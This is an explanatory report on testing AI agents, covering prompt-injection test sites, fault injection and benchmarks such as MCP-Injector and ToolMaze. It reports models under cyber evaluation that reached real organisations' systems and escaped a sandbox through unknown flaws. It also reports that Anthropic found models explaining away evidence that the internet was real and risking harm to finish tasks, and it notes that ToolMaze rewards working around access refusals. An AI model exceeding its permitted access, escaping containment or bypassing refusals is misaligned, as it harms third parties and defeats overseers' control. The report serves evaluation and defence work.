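A research agent writes the specification, filling in whatever the person left out, including the site's structure and draft images. For a shop, the specification might require product filters, a basket that keeps its contents, discount codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent turns the specification into working pages. Critic agents then open the site in a browser, look at screenshots, click and type. They check that forms reject bad input, screen-reader labels are correct, the code reports no errors and the layout fits different screens. They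 send problems back to the builder and check again after each fix, because a fix can introduce a new problem, as one does in Google's demonstration.

Google uses the sites mainly to test defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Google controls the server, so it can plant these instructions in text, an image or a hidden label at any step of a task. According to Mediasat, engineers used to select the attack by adding to the page's address, but models often detected the addition. Engineers now send the selection in a part of the request that doesn't show in the address. An engineer could write and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand, while the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer.

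All of this comes from the developer, Google, which has published no comparison between an agent's results in Mirror Dimension and its results on live sites. The critics establish only that a shop works, not that it works like a particular real shop. An invented checkout might accept a discount code that the real one would refuse, and the described process might not reveal this. The number of attack variants is little indication of how well the tests predict attacks on the live web.

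### When agents under test reached real organisations

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had gained access to real organisations' systems. The tests measured hacking ability, so the testers had instructed the models to break into a target, usually a fictional one. At least in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the models also ran without the safeguards used in the released products.

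In most of these cases, internet access was open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had supplied the test environments. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

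Irregular says its engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, but it matched a little-known real domain. The models had the simulated target's internal addresses and kept to them in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they went to the real domain. Irregular traces this to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different scenario. Until an outside investigator settles this, it is unclear whether the cause was one faulty scenario or a fault common to several.

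Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access, and said it was investigating. Google's case dates from a test in May, but Google confirmed it only in September, after a newspaper report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Gemini's internet access was also unintended. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, a Google executive said that Irregular had since changed its testing processes, and Google said that Gemini had stopped each time it identified a company as real. Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended,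 according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also used in the affected Irregular tests.

In OpenAI's larger incident, which affected the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the models used previously unknown flaws to get past a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later specified that the models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service. A review of the settings would have found these restrictions in place, as intended.

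OpenAI says that an internal team had already observed forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how far the problem went. The company's monitoring of models' reasoning also didn't cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, also examined the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)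 notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the institute said that no model had escaped its sandbox and that it had found no resulting harm. Better isolation software would not have prevented these actions unless the institute had also chosen to restrict the connection.

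Anthropic has changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. One model, for example, took genuine security certificates as a sign of simulation because it didn't recognise the issuers. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

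When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A monitor that checks each destination against a list would avoid this error.

The models in these results were told to attack, whereas a refund agent is not. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the production ChatGPT harness with its usual instructions. But part of the cause, tasks that the agent can't complete, is also present in failure tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Anthropic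 likewise warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. A tester who makes the refund service fail for a whole run deliberately creates that situation. Failure tests should therefore be at least as isolated as ordinary ones, even when the agent's job is harmless.

### Checks before a run

Testers can check that the network is isolated before any agent starts. They run a short program inside the environment that tries to contact a server they control by name, by IP address, and through every service the sandbox permits. Every attempt should fail, and the server should record no visits. The testers then run the same program on an ordinary machine to confirm that it can detect an open connection.

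Watching a few trial runs is a poor substitute for a direct probe. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, even 1,000 trial runs would have had less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem, whereas a probe could have found the open connection within seconds. Probing for known routes wouldn't have exposed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's case, so Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses. The model examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the exercise takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This seems worth the effort for an agent that can run code, while a refund agent with a fixed set of tools mostly needs the network and credential checks.

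The tester searches the settings, starting records and harness for keys and passwords, and checks that none are on the company's list of live ones. The tester then sends a trial refund and a trial email, which should reach the fake endpoints and leave no trace in the production logs. The tester also checks whether any invented names are already in use. Irregular checked its fictional company's name but missed the match, and it now proposes repeating the check before each run because people register new domains all the time.

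Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task can be solved. When a fault is permanent, the agent can't solve the task in the usual sense, so it needs another permitted way to finish, such as handing the case to a person or reporting that the refund has not gone through. The instructions should name the systems the agent may use and state the limits as rules. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, while "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. During the run, a monitor with the same list of permitted systems should end the test and alert a person as soon as the agent accesses any other system.

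## How tool failures and degraded services are injected

To make a test repeatable, the tester has to choose what goes wrong, where in the system, when it starts and how long it lasts. "The payment service fails" is too vague, because it could mean that the service refuses one refund and then recovers, is down all day, or confirms refunds with the wrong amount. The tester could instead specify that the refund tool returns "Service unavailable" the first time the agent calls it and works normally after that.

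A fault can be explicit or implicit, and transient or permanent, which gives four basic combinations.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The refund tool returns "Service unavailable" once, then works | The refund tool answers every call with "Permission denied" |
| Implicit | One order lookup shows the order as still in transit, and the next shows it as delivered | Every policy lookup returns last year's refund policy |

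A retry can clear only transient faults. If a lookup returns last year's policy, the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong, and repeating the lookup returns the same text. The agent can notice the problem only if something else, such as a date, contradicts the policy.

*AgentCheck* (2026), which presents a testing workbench for agents, suggests that explicit tool failures are easier for agents to handle. Its five agent configurations passed on average 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. The configurations used fairly weak models, such as GPT-4.1 mini.

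Before the run, the tester should also write down what counts as a good response. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends documenting the expected fallback, the acceptable loss of quality and the recovery time. Without such criteria, the tester may be tempted to accept whatever the agent did as reasonable.

### Slow, limited and outdated services

A degraded service still answers, so it can be harder to imitate than one that is down. The injector adds latency by delaying a correct response for some seconds. The delay has to be shorter than the harness's time limit, because otherwise the agent sees a timeout and the run tests a different fault.

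A rate-limited service refuses calls from a client that has made too many in a short time. AgentChaos, a fault injector for the connection between an agent and its model, imitates this by failing the first three calls and letting the rest through, according to its *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. This is easy to build, but it rewards an agent for immediately retrying three times, whereas a real rate limit would keep refusing the agent until it waited. A replica can imitate a rate limit more realistically by counting the agent's calls per minute and refusing those above the limit.

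The injector imitates a stale cache by saving an earlier response and replaying it, for example by showing an order as it was before its refund.

The schema is the agreed structure of requests and responses. A tester can change it, for example by renaming the field "amount" to "refund_amount". If the replica rejects requests that use the old name, the fault is explicit. If it ignores the old field and refunds the full order, the fault is implicit and much more dangerous.

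### How MCP-Injector works

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, one of the best-documented injectors for tool calls. It sits between the agent and the real tool server, and looks like a tool server to the agent and like an agent to the server, so neither needs changes. An earlier tool, ChaosLLM (Iannillo, 2025), also sits between an agent and its environment and imitates failures such as tool crashes and timeouts. ChaosLLM casts some doubt on the claim in *ReliabilityBench* to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering on agents.

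Suppose the agent calls the refund tool for $54.04. MCP-Injector handles the call in four steps:

1. **Observe.** It reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
2. **Decide.** It continues a fault that is already active, or draws a new one at random from a weighted list called the fault profile.
3. **Act.** It returns an error without contacting the server, delays the call, or forwards the call and alters the response.
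4. **Record.** It writes what it did to a log.

There are six kinds of fault, called operators, and a seventh setting that passes everything through unchanged. The refund examples below are invented, and the shares come from the counts in the paper.

| Operator | What the injector does | Example | Share of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Slightly alters about 8% of the words | $54.04 becomes $54.05 | 1.4% |
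| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | The order shows the wrong total and date | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | Text appears where the amount should be a number | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | "Access denied" | 71.2% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds, half the connection's time limit | The confirmation arrives late | 1.5% |
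| Silent drop | Never responds | The agent waits until something stops it | 8.2% |

The altered outputs are a crude imitation of wrong data. A policy document with a third of its words replaced would be obvious nonsense, unlike an outdated policy that still reads normally. The operators also don't cover changed schemas, shortened responses or results with missing parts. Because the injector returns its errors without forwarding the call, it never produces the case where a refund goes through but the agent receives an error.

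Each fault also follows a schedule. A permanent fault affects every later call, a transient fault affects a single call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. The injector makes its random choices from a seed, a starting number that produces the same sequence of choices each time. With the same seed and the same tool calls, the agent encounters the same faults. But the agent may make different calls on the second run, so reusing a seed makes runs comparable but doesn't guarantee that they are identical.

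The intermittent schedule shows how a sensible design can go wrong in the program. Iannillo and colleagues wanted the proportion of faulty calls to match the proportion of recurring problems that people had reported as intermittent. They imagined a fault that switches on with probability a and off with probability d at each call, which makes it active for a/(a + d) of the time. Setting this equal to the reported proportion gives

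a = d × (intermittent reports / permanent reports).

With d set to 0.3, and with 51 intermittent and 157 permanent reports of delayed responses, a is about 0.0975 for that fault. The released program, however, uses a as the chance that a selected fault affects any single call, and it keeps a fault selected for only about 4.3 calls on average. An intermittent fault therefore fires at most 0.42 times on average before the injector selects another. In the experiment, 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired were intermittent.

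### Where the fault mix came from

Iannillo and colleagues derived their mix of failures from problems that people had reported, whereas many fault tests use whatever failures their designers thought of. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers from two online directories. They took up to 200 recent issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each repository, including the discussion. Removing duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages left 57,240 threads.

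GPT-4o then classified each thread by type of failure and persistence, at a cost of about $800. Most threads (42,411) described no failure. The profile uses the 13,824 threads for which both type and persistence were clear. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand. The paper reports high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for type and 0.80 for persistence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures appear to measure agreement between the two researchers, which would not show how accurate GPT-4o was.

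Of the 13,824 reports, 91.3% describe permanent failures, 8.0% intermittent ones and 0.75% transient ones. These shares may not match those in live use, because people rarely report a tool that times out once and then works, but soon report one that fails every time. Each thread also counts once, whether the bug affected one call or a million. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the reporting bias and call the result a stress profile.

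They argue that the profile's shape is in line with a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, which found that 61.4% of the faults were consistently reproducible. The comparison gives only weak support, since 61% is far from 91% and spacecraft software is very different from MCP servers. The profile is useful for choosing which faults to test, but a developer who wants to predict live performance needs failure rates from the company's own logs.

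### What the 1,350 runs showed

The experiment used 25 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use several tools to answer a request. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each ran in three harnesses, which the paper calls agent stacks: MCP-Bench's own planner, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. Every combination of task, model and harness ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing calls through unchanged, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The pass-through runs tested whether the injector itself disturbed the agents, and it had no clear effect on their scores.

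The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were injected. GPT-4o mini scored the runs, and unfinished runs counted as 0. Unfinished runs explain little of the fall. At least 88% of runs finished for every combination of model and stack, and the score still dropped by 57% among tasks that finished both with and without faults.

This doesn't measure how badly agents recover, because every fault in the profile applied to all of the agent's tools, and 99.5% of the faults that fired were permanent. An agent that hit a permanent error had no working tool from its first call onwards, and for many tasks no good answer was possible. In one run, the agent explained that it couldn't query the map service and offered to try another approach. It scored 0 on every measure, although the same response from a refund agent would have been right. In another run, the agent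 converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues recognise that the scoring doesn't separate sensible adaptation from failure.

The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". To test this claim, the researchers divided each run's score with faults by its score without them, and compared these ratios between the two models. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The average score with faults was only about 0.4 times the score without them, so the interval includes large advantages for either model. The experiment therefore failed to detect a benefit from scale, but did not show that there is none.

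The larger model finished fewer runs under faults (91.1%, compared with 95.6% for the smaller one). However, about half of that gap was already there without faults, and when the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher. Both models were limited to a context of 16,000 tokens, which may have hurt the larger one more because it wrote longer outputs. Results from two models in one family, both far from the current frontier, aren't enough to tell whether stronger models handle faults better.

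There is slightly more evidence that the stack matters. After a fault, MCP-Bench's planner called a different tool 68% of the time, while the OpenAI and LangChain agents most often stopped calling tools and answered. Under faults, the planner's scores fell 0.93 points further than LangChain's, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.86. But the planner encountered far more faults (8.6 per run, against 2.3 for LangChain). The researchers call this result suggestive, which seems right.

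### Faults in the model's responses, in messages and in traces

An agent also depends on the service that runs its model. AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues describe in a paper for the ASE 2026 software engineering conference, alters that service's responses before they reach the harness. It can return a server error or a timeout, empty or garble the text, break its format, or cut it off at 30% of its length. In the paper's tests, cutting off the text did the most harm. The tested systems usually retried after errors and timeouts, but they passed shortened text on as if it were complete. A developer of the refund agent could add a harness check for responses that end too early.

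The project also claims that a system's architecture determines its robustness, because the systems ranked in the same order with all four models, but its own figures show that the order changed. On a set of programming problems, MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed sequence of steps, lost 46 to 49 percentage points with every model, while three other multi-agent systems lost between 15 and 24. The order of those three depended on the model. EvoMAC, for instance, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models. The data do support the narrower conclusion that a fixed sequence without later correction is fragile. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) similarly found that designs that loop back and check their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused linear ones to collapse.

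Companies sometimes divide a job among several agents. For example, one looks up an order and another approves the refund. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that dropped, delayed and altered messages between such agents on 100 tasks, using three models and three ways of connecting the agents. Among the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% failed silently, meaning that nothing stopped or rejected the faulty message at the time. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of the failures were silent. The scoring contributes to this, because some tasks required the supporting evidence to arrive as well as the right answer. In one example, a run with a correct final answer still counted as a failure.

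The same experiment shows that a tester has to specify when a fault occurs, because the effect of losing a message depended on whether the agents could still get the information. In tasks on a website's administration pages, the researchers dropped either a message returning a tool result or the later message delivering the finished evidence. They compared 110 matched runs of one model in the two layouts where messages had only one route. After losing the tool result, 82 runs later obtained another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 obtained nothing further and all failed. After losing the final evidence, no run made another tool call and none succeeded. In a third layout, a second copy of the evidence travelled by another route, and at least 94% of runs survived the loss of the final message.

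*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses injected faults to test whether a model can work out what went wrong from a trace, the detailed record of a run. To build the benchmark, AgentChaosBench, the researchers injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications and removed every sign of the injection from the traces. They then asked models to name the fault. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 9% for guessing. Its top three guesses included the correct fault in 24 of 25 cases of an ordinary tool error, but in only 1 of 25 cases where a safety check had wrongly approved a request. The four other models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and none had special training for the task. For now, testers should use the injector's log rather than the trace to establish which fault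 occurred.

### How many runs meet a fault

Even a small failure rate matters when an agent makes many calls. If each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n calls avoids every fault with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a 2% failure rate and 30 calls, this is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

| Failure rate per call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
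|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 99% |

The 2% is an assumption for this example. The blogger tian, in *fault injection*, puts the failure rate of calls to language models in production at 1 to 5%, but this is a rough claim on a personal blog and shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Rates also differ between services, so the rate for a model's API is little help in estimating the rate for a shop's payment system. A company can measure each tool's failure rate by dividing its failed calls by all its calls in the production logs. This will miss most implicit faults, because the logs record them as successes.

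Real failures also tend to come in clusters. Suppose the payment service works 98% of the time and is down for the other 2%. The average failure rate is still 2%, but if runs are short compared with the outages, only about 2% of runs hit a fault, and in those runs every payment call fails. Under the formula, many runs would have one isolated error each. A retry handles most isolated errors but does nothing during a long outage, so the two patterns call for different tests.

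### Fixed or random placement

With fixed placement, the tester names the exact call that will fail, such as the first refund request. Zhang and colleagues specify the part of the system, the input and the number of the call. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), by Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, also lets a tester choose where a fault occurs by the phase of work or the agents involved. For example, a tester can delay only the handoff from a planning agent to a coding agent, and the delay appears in the trace at that handoff.

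With random placement, every call has some chance of failing. Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate* uses this scheme, with failure rates from 10% to 50% per call. At 10%, an agent that makes 30 calls has a 96% chance of meeting at least one fault, so these rates are useful for finding an agent's weaknesses but of little use for estimating how it performs on ordinary days.

When tasks are short, more realistic failure rates leave most runs without a fault. In MCP-Injector's experiment, the median run with faults made only two tool calls. At a 2% failure rate, about 4% of runs that length would have had a fault, or about 18 out of 450. Placing the fault at a fixed point can expose nearly every run to the same fault, so the tester learns more from fewer runs. It also makes comparisons between agents fairer, because when every call has a chance of failing, an agent that makes more calls encounters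 more faults and may score worse for being thorough.

Fixed placement tests only the failures somebody thought of. Random placement can reveal that the agent handles a failed lookup and a slow refund separately but makes mistakes when both happen in one run. For the refund agent, it makes sense to start with a fixed fault at each important call, particularly the policy lookup and the refund itself, then add random faults to look for combinations it handles badly.

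### Runs in which the fault never fired

A planned fault may never happen. If the tester sets the policy lookup to fail but the agent never looks up the policy, the run proceeds normally, and the agent may even issue the correct refund by luck. Counting this run as a success under faults would make a careless agent look robust.

In MCP-Injector's experiment, 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on encountered no fault. In 29 of them the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the injector had drawn an intermittent fault that never fired. The task-completion score fell by 60% across all 450 runs and by 67% across the 395 that a fault reached.

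Leaving out the 55 runs can also skew the result, because the agents' behaviour partly determined which runs met a fault. The fault-free runs matched to those 55 scored lower than the rest (7.61 against 8.15). A report should therefore give the results with and without such runs, and the number of runs in which no fault fired. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults, of which 318 never reached the chosen message. They excluded those runs from their analysis and reported how many there were.

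Zhang and colleagues also compared each faulty run with a normal run on the same input to check for the expected sign of the fault. When the sign was missing, they repaired the injector and kept the case, because dropping such cases would have left an easier set. Some faults still left no clear sign. For example, when they delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, the measured difference ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower because the receiving agent's working time varied so much. A tester can confirm from the injector's log that such a delay took place, but needs repeated runs with and without the delay to find out whether it made any difference.

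## How agents respond to failures they can see

After an error message, the agent can retry, correct its request, switch to another tool, or stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues note that the right response to some errors, such as a missing file, depends on what the agent was trying to do.

### When to retry, switch or stop

| Response | Example for the refund agent | Right when |
|---|---|---|
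| Retry after a delay, up to a limit | The order lookup returns "Service unavailable" | The error may clear and repeating the call does no harm |
| Correct the call | The refund tool returns "Amount must not be empty" | The error names the problem and the agent knows the right value |
| Switch to another route | The search by order number no longer exists, but the search by email address works | Another tool gives the same result and the agent may use it |
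| Stop and report | The refund tool returns "Access forbidden" | No permitted way to finish remains |

The delay between retries matters most for rate limits. A common scheme is to double the wait after each failure, for example 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and then give up. That is long enough for a brief overload to pass, but not an hour's outage. Without a limit on retries, the agent would use up its steps on a service that won't recover while the customer waits.

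Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout alone doesn't prove that a payment failed. The agent should therefore repeat a refund call only if the service is idempotent or a check has shown that the money didn't go out.

An agent can reasonably switch to a second refund tool if the first is broken. But if the first tool rejects the request because the agent lacks permission, sending the same money through a general payments tool gets around a rule rather than a fault.

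### How ToolMaze tests these choices

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests retrying, switching and stopping. Its 270 simulated tools return fixed answers from lookup tables. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview generated 400 base tasks from these tools. Each task runs without a fault and with four types of fault, which are either explicit or implicit and either transient or permanent, for a total of 2,000 test cases.

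The tasks come in four levels of structure, with 100 tasks at each level:

- **C1** is a single chain of five to seven calls with no alternatives. If a tool fails permanently, the agent has to stop.
- **C2** offers a substitute for part of the chain, usually one tool for another or one tool for several smaller steps.
- **C3** offers two different sequences of tools for the same part of the job, so the agent has to replace a whole sequence.
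- **C4** combines several such choices in tasks that average 11 calls.

Zhu and colleagues decide in advance where each fault occurs. When a step can be done with more than one tool, the fault hits whichever tool the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The other route keeps working. For a given task and condition, every model gets the same faulty response.

ToolMaze uses three measures. The task success rate is the share of all runs that succeed, and stopping counts as success when the task has become impossible. The recovery rate counts only runs that met the fault:

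recovery rate = runs that met the fault and recovered / runs that met the fault.

A run counts as recovered if the agent retried successfully, found another route or rightly gave up, even if it later made an unrelated mistake. The third measure is recovery cost. Let c be the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, and c\* the smallest number that would have been enough. The cost of a successful run is

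1 − c\* / max(c, c\*),

and the cost of a failed run is 1. If four calls would have been enough and the agent made five, the cost is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

The benchmark averages recovery cost over all runs and counts a run that never reached the fault as 0, which can make a weak agent look better than it is. On C2 tasks with explicit transient faults and no warning about failures, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 38% of runs and had a recovery cost of 23.8%. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 70% and had a higher recovery cost, 28.5%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's recovery rate of 69.49% fits 41 recoveries in 59 runs, so it seems that the other 41 of its 100 runs never reached the fault. Averaging only the runs that reached the fault would avoid this problem.

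### What ToolMaze found

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, each with two prompts. The standard prompt instructs the agent to complete every part of the task. The failure-aware prompt adds a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, a note that other combinations of tools may work, and an instruction to stop and report if no approach can complete a step. The average recovery rates with the failure-aware prompt are given below, with the two implicit figures calculated from the gaps reported in the paper.

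| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| Implicit | 27.69% | 17.58% |

Most agents can repeat a call when an error message suggests it, but they do much worse when repeating it won't help. Their recovery rate is on average 37.15 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones, a relative fall of about 62%. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, but only because agents already recover poorly from the explicit ones.

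The implicit faults in ToolMaze are also fairly easy to notice. The instructions for generating them require errors that are detectable by common sense, without outside information, such as a negative price, weather for the wrong city, or a stated total of ten items when the list contains two.

The warning helped some models far more than others. The table gives task success in percent, before and after adding it.

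| Model | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Implicit transient | Implicit permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 → 44 | 23 → 25 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42 | 42 → 49 | 19 → 24 | 3 → 10 | 2 → 6 |

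When the prompt warned about failures, GPT-5.5's average success over the four kinds of fault rose from 31% to 44%. The effect on visible errors was clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which, once warned, did nearly as well with a transient error as with none. It could evidently retry but often didn't until the prompt mentioned failures. A developer can add such a warning in minutes, and a test that leaves it out may underrate the model.

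But the warning may also make agents reject good data or give up on tasks that they could have finished. Zhu and colleagues used it only in runs with faults, so we can't tell how often this happens. The two sets of fault-free results seem to be repeats with the same standard prompt. They differ by up to 3.5 points for a single model, which gives an idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

Stopping was the hardest response to elicit. On C1 tasks with an explicit permanent fault, where the agent should give up, no model succeeded in more than 9% of runs with the standard prompt. Failing agents typically went on to call later tools after a step they couldn't complete, partly because the prompt told them not to skip any part of the task and didn't mention stopping. When the warning permitted stopping, Gemini's success on these tasks rose from 9% to 60%, but Claude's rose only from 6% to 21%.

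Permission to stop can also make an agent stop too early. With the warning, GPT-5.5 responded correctly to 86% of explicit permanent faults on C1 tasks. On C3 tasks, where it should have switched to a different sequence of tools, it recovered from only 5%, down from 11% without the warning. A single average would hide the difference, so testers should report results separately for tasks that call for stopping and tasks that call for switching.

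ToolMaze also rewards some switches that a company might not want. Its explicit permanent errors include "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", as well as tools that no longer exist. If the task has another route, the agent scores by taking it, whatever the reason for the error. Anyone testing the refund agent should separate breakdowns from refusals and count working around a refusal as a failure unless the policy allows it.

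### Does recovery lag behind size?

Zhu and colleagues claim that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion does. This figure is the ratio of the slopes of two straight lines, which they fitted to results from the six open-weight models they tested, against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Success without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, while recovery rose by 4.88 points.

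Two of the six models allow a rough check because they belong to the same family, Qwen3.5, and differ in size by a little more than tenfold (35 and 397 billion parameters). For that difference, the fit predicts a gain of nearly 19 points in success without faults. The larger model gained 0.5 points in one set of runs (41.5% to 42.0%) and 6.5 in the other (38.0% to 44.5%). Its average recovery over the four kinds of fault was 0.1 points higher with the standard prompt and 3.2 points higher with the warning. Since size made little difference to either measure here, the slopes must come largely from differences between companies' models, which vary in design and training as well as size.

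The average recovery rate also includes the implicit faults, which most of these models rarely noticed at any size, and these near-zero scores lower the slope for recovery. The paper gives no confidence interval for the ratio, and one based on six models would be wide. Iannillo and colleagues also did not detect a benefit from scale with their injector. The figure of 3.66 therefore isn't a sound basis for predicting how much better a larger model will recover.

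There is better support for the more limited claim that success on fault-free tasks is a poor guide to recovery. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate on fault-free tasks of the nine models but recovered from only about 60% of explicit transient faults. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B recovered from 78% of them, although it completed only 42% of the fault-free tasks. With the warning, Claude recovered from 91% and Qwen from 83%, so the ranking depends on the prompt as well as the model.

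### ReliabilityBench and repeated runs

ToolMaze's percentages on each group of 100 tasks are whole numbers, which suggests one run per task and condition. They therefore don't show how often an agent would recover from the same fault every time. An earlier framework, *ReliabilityBench* from January 2026, includes repetition in its main measure, the reliability surface

R(k, ε, λ).

The metric is the average pass^k over a set of tasks when the tester rewords the requests with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. At ε = 0.2, for example, a request may contain irrelevant details or correct itself halfway, and at λ = 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls fail. Testing both together makes sense because customers still phrase requests badly when services fail, and an agent that handles each problem alone may not handle both.

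The experiment measured only a small part of this surface, using 20 tasks, two runs of each, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were already old when the paper appeared. It compared two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model criticises its own failed attempt. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 visible faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The paper concludes that simpler designs are more robust, but this difference could be due to chance. Even if the faults were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −3 to 31 percentage points.

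The paper's finding that rate limits do the most harm has even weaker support. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) with only rate limits, compared with 77 of 80 (96.25%) with a mixture of faults. The paper also advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, although the experiment includes no production data.

The choice of k can change how good an agent looks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. Another agent might always succeed on half of its tasks and succeed 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is

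(1⁸ + 0.8⁸) / 2 = 58%.

The second agent is easier to deploy because the company could give people the half of the work that the agent does unreliably. The tester can't distinguish the two agents by their average alone, so they have to run each task several times.

Detecting the effect of a fault also takes more runs than most of these experiments had. Suppose the success rate falls from 90% to 80% when the policy lookup fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a tester needs about

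(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

independent runs in each condition, or about 200. Halving the difference, to a fall from 90% to 85%, raises the number to almost 700.

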